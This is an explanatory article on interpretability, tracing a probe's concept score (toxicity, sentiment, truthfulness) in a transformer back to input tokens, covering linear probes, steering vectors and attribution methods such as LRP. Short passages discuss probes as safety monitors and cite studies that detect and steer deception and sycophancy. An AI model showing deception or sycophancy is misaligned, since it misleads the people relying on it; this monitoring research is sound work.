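# Tracing a concept inside a transformer back to the input tokens

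## Concepts, layers and input evidence

Language models compute with long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers correspond to concepts such as toxicity, sentiment or truth. Researchers can measure how strongly a concept is present while a model processes a prompt. Tracing the concept back to the input means finding which words of the prompt produced that measurement, and by what route through the model.

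*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that mentions a harassment report, quotes a toxic sentence from it, and then carries on neutrally with "The platform". The model may well continue with a harmless word, "removed". Yet a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as its input, can still register toxicity at that point. The probe could be responding to the quoted insult, which is the obvious candidate, or to the word "harassment" outside the quotation. Anyone who wants to use the probe as a safety monitor needs to know which.

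### Inside a transformer

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In the original 2017 transformer, these vectors had 512 entries (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025). From there on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. It passes through a stack of layers, often between 12 and 96 of them, and each layer adds something to it.

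Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between positions. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "it" refers to the chicken. If the last word is changed to "wide", "it" refers to the road. To represent either sentence properly, a model has to carry information from "chicken" or "road" to a later position.

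An attention head does this with three learned matrices, which turn the vector at each position into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position *i* with the key at an earlier position *j* measures how well the two match. A softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive weights that add up to 1. The head then averages the values using those weights, and one more matrix maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. A layer runs several heads in parallel.

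The other main part of a layer is the MLP, or feedforward network, which works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a wider hidden layer (2,048 entries in the original transformer), sets the negative entries to zero or applies a similar but smoother function, and compresses the result back to the vector's original size. In most current designs, a normalisation step comes before attention and another before the MLP. The standard form subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which keeps the numbers in a workable range.

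Write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position *i* as it enters a layer, and $N$ for normalisation. The layer computes

$$u_i = x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha^{h}_{ij}\,N(x_j)\,W_V^{h}W_O^{h}, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = u_i + \mathrm{MLP}(N(u_i)),$$

where *h* runs over the heads and the attention weights are

$$\alpha^{h}_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_{j}\!\left(\frac{q^{h}_i\cdot k^{h}_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),$$

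with $d_k$ the length of the query and key vectors. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into one number per word in the vocabulary, the word's logit, and another softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

### Concepts as directions

Single entries of the residual stream rarely match anything a person would recognise, but directions do so more often. In early word embeddings, the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman", which suggested that gender had its own direction. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace this idea to its current form, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In the formal version in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), each concept has a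 vector, and the hidden state is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present.

Representing features as directions is appealing partly because a layer can store many of them. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, which interfere with one another only a little. According to *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the number of features that a layer can store this way, and still make available to a linear readout, can be exponential in the number of neurons.

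*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things people have meant by "linear representation". The first is geometric, as in the king and queen example. The second is measurement, where a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on activations) can detect the concept. The third is intervention, where adding a suitable vector, called a steering vector, to the activations changes how strongly the model expresses the concept, for instance by switching its output from English to French.

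To build a probe for toxicity, researchers collect toxic and benign texts, record the model's activations $h$ on each, and fit a logistic regression $p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b)$. The weights $w$, scaled to length one, serve as the concept direction $v$. A simpler recipe skips the classifier and uses the difference between the two groups' average activations, $v = (\mu_1-\mu_0)/\lVert\mu_1-\mu_0\rVert$. Either way, the concept score on a new prompt is the dot product

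$$s = v\cdot x,$$

where $x$ is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. This is the number that a trace has to explain.

The hypothesis that models represent features as directions is only partly true. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version is false because GPT2-small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle, and several models arrange numbers along a spiral when they add. The weak version claims so little that it is almost impossible to refute and guarantees little about any particular concept. Whether a researcher finds a direction for a concept also depends on how they define the concept. When Neel Nanda and co-authors trained linear probes on a model of the board game Othello, the probes distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy,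 but distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's with 99% accuracy.

Toxicity and sentiment are among the better-supported cases, and probes and steering both work best for them in the middle layers. The evidence for those layers is experimental, though. Lee and colleagues point out that the best-known theoretical results, including those of Park and colleagues, apply only to the last layer.

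A direction can also encode more than its name suggests. Park and colleagues observe that if French text in the training data were mostly about men, a probe for French could absorb some maleness too. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (Karlekar, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical consequence of this problem, that a direction learned in one context often fails in another. For toxicity, the contexts it tests are the groups that the text is about. A trace explains the score of the direction it is given, so if a "toxicity" direction partly encodes the mention of a minority group, an accurate trace will point to the group's name, and the fault will be in the probe rather than the trace.

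### Dividing a score among tokens

The main tools are about a decade old. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced LRP, which passes a classifier's score back through the layers to the pixels of an image. *What is relevant in a text document?* applied it to words. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients, which accumulates gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, turned linear classifiers on activations into "concept activation vectors". They used these to measure how much stripes matter to the prediction "zebra", rather than to find what in the picture produced the stripes. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*,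 introduced attribution patching, a fast gradient estimate of the effect of swapping one internal activation for another. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, date that work to 2022.

Sundararajan and colleagues define an attribution as a list of numbers $(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of input $i$ to the output, relative to a baseline. For a concept trace, the inputs are tokens and the output is the concept score. The baseline is an input that represents absence, which is needed because holding a cause responsible involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A black picture works well enough for images, but text has no such natural blank. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, average embeddings and random text as candidates, and warns that the choice can change the results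 dramatically.

Most methods also aim for conservation, meaning that the shares add up. In LRP the total relevance is the same at every layer and equals the score:

$$\sum_{k}R_k^{(\ell+1)} = \sum_{k}R_k^{(\ell)} = \dots = s.$$

The property that input attributions add up to a known total is usually called completeness. With integrated gradients, that total is the score on the prompt minus the score on the baseline, so it equals the prompt's score only if the baseline scores zero.

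An attribution can satisfy conservation and still be useless, as Bach and colleagues prove with a linear classifier. Suppose one word adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 1, for a total of 2. Shares of +3 and −1 conserve the total, but so do shares of +1.5 and +0.5, which split the 2 in proportion to the size of each contribution and ignore its sign. The second split is useless because it presents a word that lowered the score as one that raised it.

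People want an attribution to be faithful, meaning that it agrees with what the model does when someone changes the attributed parts. The simplest check is to remove one token, run the model again and record the change in the score, called the token's leave-one-out effect. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a related test that perturbs tokens in the order a method ranks them and measures the change in the model's prediction. Both checks can mislead, because an altered sentence is unlike most of what the model saw in training and its score may change for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could find no empirical test that distinguished a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or an artefact of the perturbation, so they turned to axioms instead.

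### Why tracing is hard

Transformers depart from a weighted sum of the tokens at every layer, so a token's share of the concept score can't simply be read off as its term in such a sum.

First, attention mixes information across token positions. Suppose the probe in the harassment example reads the residual stream at the last position. That stream started as the embedding of "platform", so any information it contains about the insult arrived through attention, possibly via several intermediate positions. Attention weights alone don't reveal the route, because each set describes a single layer and doesn't show what the value vectors contained. Bau Lab also cite experiments in which very different attention patterns led to the same prediction.

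The softmax then makes each token's weight depend on the other tokens. Because the weights must add up to 1, removing one token raises the weights of all the others. A token can also matter through its value, which is the content the head moves, or through its key, which affects how much weight every position receives. An opening quotation mark might carry no toxicity itself and still shift a head's weight towards the insult. Whether it should get credit for that is partly a matter of convention. Normalisation creates a similar dependence within a single vector, since the standard deviation it divides by is computed from everything in the vector.

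MLPs add flat regions and thresholds. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, but the function is flat from $x = 1$ onward, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero and a method that relies on it gives $x$ no credit. Thresholds can lead to too much credit instead. If a hidden unit becomes active only when two words are both present, removing either word removes the unit's whole contribution, so the two leave-one-out effects add up to twice that contribution.

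### What to explain, and which way to calculate

Any trace depends on two choices that discussions of the subject often conflate. The first is the target, which can be an output token or an internal concept. The second is whether to calculate from the target down to the tokens or from the tokens up to the target.

Most attribution work explains why the model produced a certain next token. Palit and colleagues call this a "token bottleneck", because a concept may be present inside the model without showing in the word that comes out. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they traced both the toxicity score and the next token for the same prompts, then disabled the internal features that appeared in only one of the two traces. Disabling the features specific to toxicity lowered the score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Disabling those specific to the next token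 changed that token every time but left the score at 101.8. For toxicity, at least, explaining why the model wrote "removed" does not explain the probe's score. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where disabling the features specific to the concept changed the next token in a quarter of cases.

An attribution method can run upwards or downwards through the layers, whether its target is an output or a concept. LRP runs downwards, and so does the method in *DeltaTrace* (2026), which attributes the probability of a whole response to the input tokens in a single reverse pass. DecompX, an earlier method, runs upwards. It splits each internal vector into parts that belong to different input tokens and carries the parts through the layers to the prediction head, so its target is also an output. The same calculation could stop at a middle layer and take the dot product of each token's part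 with a concept direction. Similarly, a downward method can start from a concept score instead of a logit.

In a purely linear network, tracing forward or backward would give the same answer, because the score would be a product of matrices, $v^{\top}A_L\cdots A_1x$, which can be multiplied out from either end. Every layer of a real transformer has nonlinear steps, such as a softmax, a normalisation or an MLP. A tracing method needs a rule for splitting the output of each step among its inputs, and methods with different rules can give different answers for the same prompt.

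## The concept score as the thing to be explained

Before starting a trace, we must choose the number to explain. Here that number is the concept score, $S = v\cdot h_{\ell,t}$, where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$.

Like a concept score, a word's logit is a dot product, in this case between the final residual stream, after normalisation, and that word's vector in the output matrix. Methods that explain logits therefore carry over to concept scores with little change. For a logit, the model's design fixes the output matrix and the final layer, but for a concept score a researcher chooses $v$, $\ell$ and $t$, and each choice affects which tokens the score is attributed to.

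### Raw score, logit or probability

A logistic probe offers two alternatives to the raw score $S$: its logit, $z = w\cdot h + b$, and its probability, $p = \sigma(z)$. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, spell out a step between the fitted weights and the concept direction that is easy to miss. Researchers often standardise activations before fitting, which means subtracting the training mean $\mu_j$ from each coordinate and dividing by its standard deviation $s_j$. The weights then apply to standardised activations, and on the raw residual stream they would point the wrong way. To convert them, divide each weight by the standard deviation, $\omega_j = w_j/s_j$, and fold the means into the bias, $b' = b - \omega\cdot\mu$. With $v = \omega/\lVert\omega\rVert$, this gives

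$$z = \omega\cdot h + b' = \lVert\omega\rVert\,S + b'.$$

The factor $\lVert\omega\rVert$ multiplies every token's share equally, so it doesn't change their proportions. The bias $b'$ doesn't come from any token, so a trace that has to add up to $z$ must either list it as a leftover term or spread it over the tokens. Tracing the raw score $S$ avoids this problem, but raw scores are harder to interpret. At $z = 0$ the probe is undecided, whereas a raw score of 5 could be high for one direction and below average for another. Subtracting the score of a baseline prompt cancels the bias, and zero then means that the prompt scores the same as the baseline.

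Probability is usually the worst choice of the three. Raising $z$ from 0 to 2 moves $p$ from 0.50 to 0.88, but raising it from 4 to 6 only moves $p$ from 0.982 to 0.998. If a prompt contains several insults and $p is already close to 1, removing any one of them barely changes $p$, so each looks irrelevant. Ranking tokens by the effect of removing each one gives the same order for $z$ and $p$, since $p$ always rises with $z$. But the sizes of the effects differ, and shares that add up for $z$ will not add up for $p$.

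### Layer, position and contrast

A score at layer $\ell$ reflects only the computation up to that layer, so the choice of layer determines how much of the model's processing a trace covers. The usual advice is to choose the layer where the probe is most accurate, but accuracy sometimes doesn't distinguish between layers. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a full logistic probe distinguished the tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B. Projecting onto a single fixed direction narrowed the choice to layers 0 to 15, but did not single out layer 5, where intervening had the largest effect.

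Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, had more success with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also has 32 layers. They ranked layers by AUROC, the probability that a random example of the behaviour scores higher than a random counterexample. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs neither a threshold nor a bias. The best layer was 12 for deception, 19 for sycophancy and 20 for recognising high-stakes situations. They attribute this to sycophancy and high-stakes recognition needing more computation. A reply is sycophantic only if it agrees with a false claim, so the model has to combine the reply's stance with the truth of the claim. If they are right, a trace of sycophancy from layer 12 would miss much of that computation.

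Position raises a similar issue. Many probes use the last token, on the assumption that attention has gathered everything relevant there. The alternative is to average over $T$ positions:

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} v\cdot h_{\ell,t} = v\cdot\bar h_{\ell}.$$

Averaging is linear, so the trace of the average is the average of the traces. But averaging shifts credit between tokens. A token now gets credit through every later position it influences, which favours early tokens, and evidence that appears at only one position counts for $1/T$ of what it did before.

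Whether a probe should use every token or only the last depends on where the evidence lies. On real conversations labelled for high stakes, Bajwa and Poesio got AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77 from probes that used every token and about 0.69 from those that used only the last. For sycophancy, the last token worked better because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word, so averaging diluted the signal. A third type of probe learned its own weights for the positions, and in one example put 0.38 of the weight on the word that echoed the user's answer. Those weights come from a softmax over the activations, so a trace of such a probe must go through one more nonlinear step before it reaches the residual stream.

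*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) uses another variant. It subtracts the mean activation over 20,000 sentences from each position's vector, takes the cosine with $v$, and averages the results. Because of the subtraction, a position's cosine is zero when its component along $v$ equals that of the mean activation. The cosine complicates tracing because it divides by the vector's length, so a token can lower the score by adding something unrelated to the concept that makes the vector longer.

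A researcher can also explain the contrast between two concepts, $S_A - S_B = (v_A - v_B)\cdot h$. This is still a single dot product, so any tracing method can handle it, and tokens that contribute equally to both concepts cancel out. If a toxicity direction responds to negative sentiment in general, subtracting a negative-sentiment score should leave the words that are toxic and not just negative. However, a token's positive share of the contrast is ambiguous, because the token may have raised the first score or lowered the second. Contrasts are also common at the output. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) uses them because the output vector of any single word mostly points in a direction shared by all words.

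### Three targets

Let $u$ be a steering vector, $\alpha$ the steering strength, and $M$ a measure of the output, such as the difference between two words' logits. The question "How much of this concept came from this token?" can refer to three different quantities.

| Target | Formula | What a token's share measures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reading | $w\cdot h + b$ | its contribution to making the concept detectable |
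| Projection onto a steering vector | $u\cdot h$ | how far it moved the activation along that vector |
| Steering effect | $M(h+\alpha u) - M(h)$ | how much it strengthened or weakened the vector's effect on the output |

The probe reading and the projection require the same calculation with different directions. The steering effect differs because it depends on all the layers after $\ell$. If those layers were linear, adding $\alpha u$ would change $M$ by the same amount on every prompt, so no token could influence the steering effect. A token's share of the steering effect therefore measures only how the context amplifies or dampens the vector as it passes through the nonlinear steps. For example, a word could have a share of zero even if it is the main reason an email looks like spam.

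Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Noir*, measured these shares for a spam filter. They asked Llama-3.2-1B to classify emails from the Enron collection as "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail), and recorded the gap $g$ between the logits of the two words with and without steering. They then replaced one token at a time with a padding token and measured the change in the steering effect:

$$a_i = \big[g_{\text{steered}}(x) - g(x)\big] - \big[g_{\text{steered}}(x_{i\to\text{pad}}) - g(x_{i\to\text{pad}})\big].$$

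Some of the largest values belonged to tokens outside the email, namely the word "classification:" and the start-of-text marker. Among the words of the emails, "smtp", "refinance" and "online" increased the effect for spam, while "Subject" and "no" mattered most for ham. Bobe and colleagues conclude that steering amplifies features the model already uses for the task, and "refinance" fits that conclusion well. The tokens outside the email are harder to interpret, because replacing "classification:" with padding breaks the prompt, which could weaken steering whatever the email contained. The appendix calls the values Shapley values, which average a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens, but the procedure it describes is plain leave-one-out.

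Defining a steering effect also requires fixing the strength and the positions. According to *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), the range of strengths that works varies substantially between concepts, prompts and methods. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses a maximum strength of 5 for a Gemma model when it adds the vector at every prompt token, and 50 when it adds the vector only at the last one. $M$ also needs extending if the output is a whole response rather than one word. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) does this by treating each position of the response as a separate sample. The steered and unsteered runs have identical text and differ only in their hidden states.

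Even the choice of $M$ can reverse the result. Bajwa and Poesio measured steering by whether the model classified a transcript as showing the behaviour, and by how strongly the model's own replies showed it. Another language model rated the replies from 1 to 10. They steered towards sycophancy on arithmetic questions with a mean-difference vector, at a strength equal to the gap between the two classes. The reply rating rose from about 1 to 9.42, while the model's classification of transcripts shifted away from sycophancy. The replies also became much less coherent.

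### Why the best reader may be a poor lever

A probe is trained only to separate two groups of activations, so its direction can depend on any feature that helps separate them. Suppose two coordinates of the residual stream hold $(c+n,\;n)$, where $c$ is the strength of the concept and $n$ is something unrelated, such as the formality of the text. The best reading direction is proportional to $(1,-1)$, because subtracting the second coordinate cancels $n$ and leaves $c$. The difference between the average activations with and without the concept points along $(1,0)$, since $n$ averages out. Steering along $(1,0)$ changes only the first coordinate, whereas steering along $(1,-1)$ would also lower the second and disturb whatever later layers compute from formality.

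The reading direction $(1,-1)$ is better for tracing here, even though it is the worse steering vector. A token that supplies only formality adds $(n,n)$ to the stream. This contributes nothing to the score along $(1,-1)$ but contributes $n$ to the score along $(1,0)$, so tracing along $(1,0)$ would credit the token with a concept it didn't carry.

There is a second reason, which has to do with the layers above. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, work out what adding a small vector $v$ does to the output. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the output logits with respect to $h$, $p$ the vector of next-word probabilities, and $r_c$ a vector with a 1 for every word that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other word. The total probability of the concept's words is $r_c\cdot p$, and to first order it changes by

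$$\Delta(r_c\cdot p) \approx \mathrm{Cov}_p(r_c, Jv) = \sigma_p(Jv)\;\sigma_p(r_c)\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r_c, Jv),$$

where the covariance, standard deviations and correlation run over the vocabulary, weighted by $p$. The factor $\sigma_p(Jv)$, which they call capacity, is how strongly the output reacts to $v$ at all. Responsiveness, $\sigma_p(r_c)$, is small if the concept's words have almost no probability in this context, or already have nearly all of it. Alignment, the correlation, is high if the reaction favours the concept's words over others. Ordinary probe training optimises none of these.

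Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, capacity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions (the medians for each model), around 1% of the residual stream's dimensions. Mean-difference directions had 26% more capacity than probe directions. When Shafran and Geva constrained their probes to the high-capacity subspace, the median steering score rose by between 17% (Llama) and 118% (Gemma), while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. So one direction can both detect and steer a concept reasonably well, but nothing in standard training favors such a direction.

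Because $J$ and $p$ depend on the prompt, the same vector has different effects in different places. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", adding a "green" direction at the last position has high capacity but an alignment of only 0.14. Adding it at the word "green", seven positions earlier, has an alignment of 0.88, and its first-order effect on the probability of answering "green" is 3.2 times as large.

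The other 2026 measurements mostly agree that the direction that reads a concept best is not the one that steers it best, but they don't agree on a rule for which direction to use. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression read best and mean-difference vectors steered best for deception and high stakes. For high stakes, the logistic direction read only slightly better than the mean difference (an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737 on unfamiliar data) but steered much worse. On a scale where 1 means a full shift from the typical low-stakes judgement to the typical high-stakes one, the logistic direction reached 0.32 and the mean difference 1.34. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, possibly because of the templated replies, and they did not try steering with the last-token direction that had read best. A mean-difference vector also steered poorly in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026),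 which studies how models resolve conflicting instructions. Its separation of the classes predicted that it would be the best vector to add, but it scored 0.156, while steering peaked at 0.530. *Centered Ablation* (2026) reports the same problem for removal, since the most discriminative direction it tested was the least effective to ablate.

Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2-2B about invented places such as Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly distinguished invented entities from real ones. But a detection direction built from output words had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that produces refusals, and adding a mean-difference detection direction made the model refuse less and fabricate more. For formatting, by contrast, a single direction distinguished plain JSON from JSON in code fences and, when added, removed the fences on every query.

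The cosine between two directions is an unreliable test of whether a reading direction will steer. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports cosines of 0.01 to 0.09 between probes for human values and the vectors that steer them. But when Galeone and colleagues compared a detector built from activations with a separately built control direction, the cosine was close to chance even for formatting, which is easy to steer. Many nearly perpendicular directions can detect the same thing, so the angle to any one of them is weak evidence about steering.

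As with directions, the best layer for reading a concept may not be the best for steering it. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, traced emotion in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and found that probes did best at layer 27, the last of the 28, while steering peaked at layer 20. Adding a "joy" vector at layer 27 raised the joy in the output by 0.02, no more than a random vector did. Adding it at four middle layers raised joy by 0.55. The paper's headline 26-fold gap therefore compares four layers with one. A single injection at layer 18 raised joy by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. In all three models tested, the best steering layer was roughly half to three quarters of the way up, which the paper calls a regularity rather than a universal law. That caution is warranted, since Bajwa and Poesio found that the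 best steering layers for both sycophancy and high stakes were 6 to 10 of 32.

### Decodable does not mean used

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025) shows this in LLaVA-Next, a model that takes images as well as text. In layers throughout the network, linear probes could identify what an image showed from the activations at its token positions. But setting those activations to zero at any layer after the twelfth left the model's descriptions as coherent as before, because the model had already copied the necessary information to the text positions. A concept score from an image position in layer 20 would therefore be accurate but have almost no bearing on the answer.

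Researchers have known about this gap for years. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two early responses. The control task gives words random labels to see how much of a probe's success is memorisation. Elazar and colleagues removed the directions a probe had found and checked whether the model's performance suffered.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied the removal idea to a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features once by alignment with the probe's weights and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The top 200 features in each ranking had 22 in common. Removing features that ranked high on both lists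 flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. However, removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score about five times as much as removing the shared ones.

The gap between the shared and probe-only features is smaller than it first appears. Over five resamples of the data, the averages were 10.5% for the shared features and 5.9% for the probe-only features. On held-out statements, they were 12.2% and 8.5%. The comparison also favors the shared features, because they were chosen partly for how sensitive the answer was to them. Even so, a feature's alignment with the probe only weakly indicates whether the model uses it.

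Removal tests can also miss information that a model uses. Galeone and colleagues deleted the component along their detection direction and found that the model's prediction for Norlandia hardly changed. But they had also found two nearly perpendicular directions that each detected invented entities almost perfectly, so deleting one could easily leave the information intact in the other. *Refit the Probe* (2026) raises this objection to removal tests in general and recommends training a new probe after every removal to check whether the information is gone. When it erased the whole subspace, so that no linear probe could recover the information, it found that the models did depend on that information.

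A trace of $S$ therefore follows one readable copy of a concept back to the tokens. The model's output may depend on that copy, on another, or on none. This doesn't matter for a monitor that raises an alarm when the score is high, because the goal there is to explain the score. Explaining the model's behavior requires either tracing back from the output or separately testing whether the direction affects the output.

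### A running example

A model with a single attention head is small enough to solve by hand and still shows why methods give different results. The head is at a later position and attends only to two earlier tokens. The concept score is the component of the head's output along $v$, with no contribution from an MLP, normalisation or anything else. For example, the first token could be an insult and the second a mildly negative word.

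Multiply the first token's embedding by $a$ and the second's by $b$. A value of 1 leaves a token as it is, and 0 blanks it out. The tokens' values along the concept direction are $4a$ and $b$, and their attention logits are $a\ln 3$ and 0. The softmax turns these logits into weights in the ratio $3^a$ to 1. Hence

$$S(a,b) = \frac{3^a}{3^a+1}\cdot 4a + \frac{1}{3^a+1}\cdot b = \frac{4a\cdot 3^a + b}{3^a+1}.$$

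| $a$ | $b$ | Attention weights | $S(a,b)$ | Drop from 3.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.75, 0.25 | 3.25 | – |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75, 0.25 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.00 | 3.25 |

The leave-one-out effects are 2.75 for the first token and 0.25 for the second when removing a token means blanking it. A blanked token stays in the softmax and still takes up attention. Deleting the token from the prompt would instead give the other token a weight of 1, so the score would be 1 without the first token and 4 without the second. The second token's effect would then be −0.75, because its presence draws attention away from the insult.

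With blanking, the two effects add up to 3.00, but blanking both tokens lowers the score by 3.25. The softmax causes this 0.25 difference. The first token contributes $0.75\times 4 = 3$ through its value, but blanking it also doubles the second token's attention weight from 0.25 to 0.50. This doubles the second token's contribution, which offsets 0.25 of the loss.

Blanking the tokens one after the other accounts for the full 3.25, but the split depends on the order. If the first token is blanked first, it accounts for 2.75 of the drop and the second token for 0.50. If the second token is blanked first, it accounts for 0.25 and the first token for 3.00. Any attribution that adds up to 3.25 has to give the 0.25 that differs between the two orders to one token or divide it between them, and removing tokens one at a time provides no rule for doing so.

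## Relevance propagation through a transformer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses a fixed rule for each type of operation in the network to divide the relevance at the operation's output among its inputs. It applies these rules layer by layer from the score back to the embeddings, then adds up the relevance of all the entries in each token's embedding to get that token's share of the score. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass, however long the prompt is, and doesn't require choosing an order for blanking tokens.

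Researchers largely agree on the rules for linear layers, activation functions and normalisation, but not on those for attention, where a 2022 treatment and a 2024 treatment often produce different results.

### From conservation to rules

Take a unit in a linear layer with output $z_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j$, and suppose that relevance $R_j$ has reached it from above. Conservation requires the inputs' shares to add up to $R_j$, but many splits do that. LRP uses the one that is proportional to each input's signed contribution, $x_i w_{ij}$. Since an input usually feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of what it gets from each:

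$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

If two words contribute 3 and −1 to a score of 2, the epsilon rule gives them shares of 3 and −1, so the word that lowered the score gets a negative share.

The small constant $\varepsilon$ limits the very large shares that arise when inputs nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99, the output is 0.01, and dividing by it turns a relevance of 1 into shares of 300 and −299. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 shrinks the shares to about 27 and −27, but they then add up to only 0.09, so $\varepsilon$ has absorbed most of the relevance. In practice $\varepsilon$ is tiny compared with most outputs and absorbs very little.

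Biases absorb relevance too. If the inputs contribute 3 and −1 and the bias adds 0.5, a fifth of the relevance goes to the bias, which belongs to no token. The token shares therefore add up exactly to the score only in a model without biases. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting all biases to zero to check that an implementation is correct.

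The residual connection adds a layer's output to the stream, so it needs no new rule beyond the one for sums. Each entry's relevance divides between the old stream and the layer's output in proportion to how much each contributed to that entry.

An activation function $g$ has one input and one output, so the identity rule passes all the relevance straight through. This amounts to replacing the function's slope at $z$ with $g(z)/z$, the slope of the line from the origin to $(z, g(z))$. An input in a flat region can still get zero relevance, though. In the earlier example $f(x) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, the ReLU outputs zero, so the whole output of 1 comes from the constant. LRP therefore assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to $x$, and the gradient with respect to $x$ is also zero.

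Doubling a vector also doubles the standard deviation that normalisation divides it by, so the output stays almost the same. This is a problem for multiplying each input by its gradient, because that method measures sensitivity to this kind of scaling. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) proves that only a fraction $\delta/(\delta+\mathrm{Var})$ of the relevance remains after normalisation, where $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance and $\delta$ is the small constant that normalisation adds to it. With a variance of 1 and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that is about one part in a million.

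They solve this by treating the standard deviation as a fixed number, which makes normalisation linear, so that it conserves relevance. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) derive the same treatment from a Taylor expansion around zero. However, the trace then gives a token no relevance, positive or negative, for changing the standard deviation. If a word adds a large component unrelated to the concept, and so shrinks the concept's component after normalisation, the trace won't show this effect.

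The last rule is for products of two numbers that both depend on the input, such as an attention weight and a value. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole product, so Achtibat and colleagues give each factor half of the relevance. They show that this split matches the factors' Shapley values with a baseline of zero. Applying the epsilon rule to each factor, with the other as its weight, would give both the full relevance and double the total. The alternative is to treat one factor as a constant and give all the relevance to the other.

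### Two treatments of attention

An attention head's output is $o = \sum_i A_i V_i$, where $A_i$ is the weight on token $i$ and $V_i$ is that token's value vector. A token's gradient includes its effect on the output through its value and through its key, which changes the weights. Ali and colleagues prove that multiplying inputs by gradients generally breaks conservation in attention heads. In the running example, this method gives the first token 3.62 and the second 0.25, for a total of 3.87 instead of 3.25.

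Their method, which later papers call CP-LRP (for conservative propagation), holds the attention weights constant. This makes the head a linear layer with weights $A_i$, so the epsilon rule sends all the relevance to the values and none to the queries and keys.

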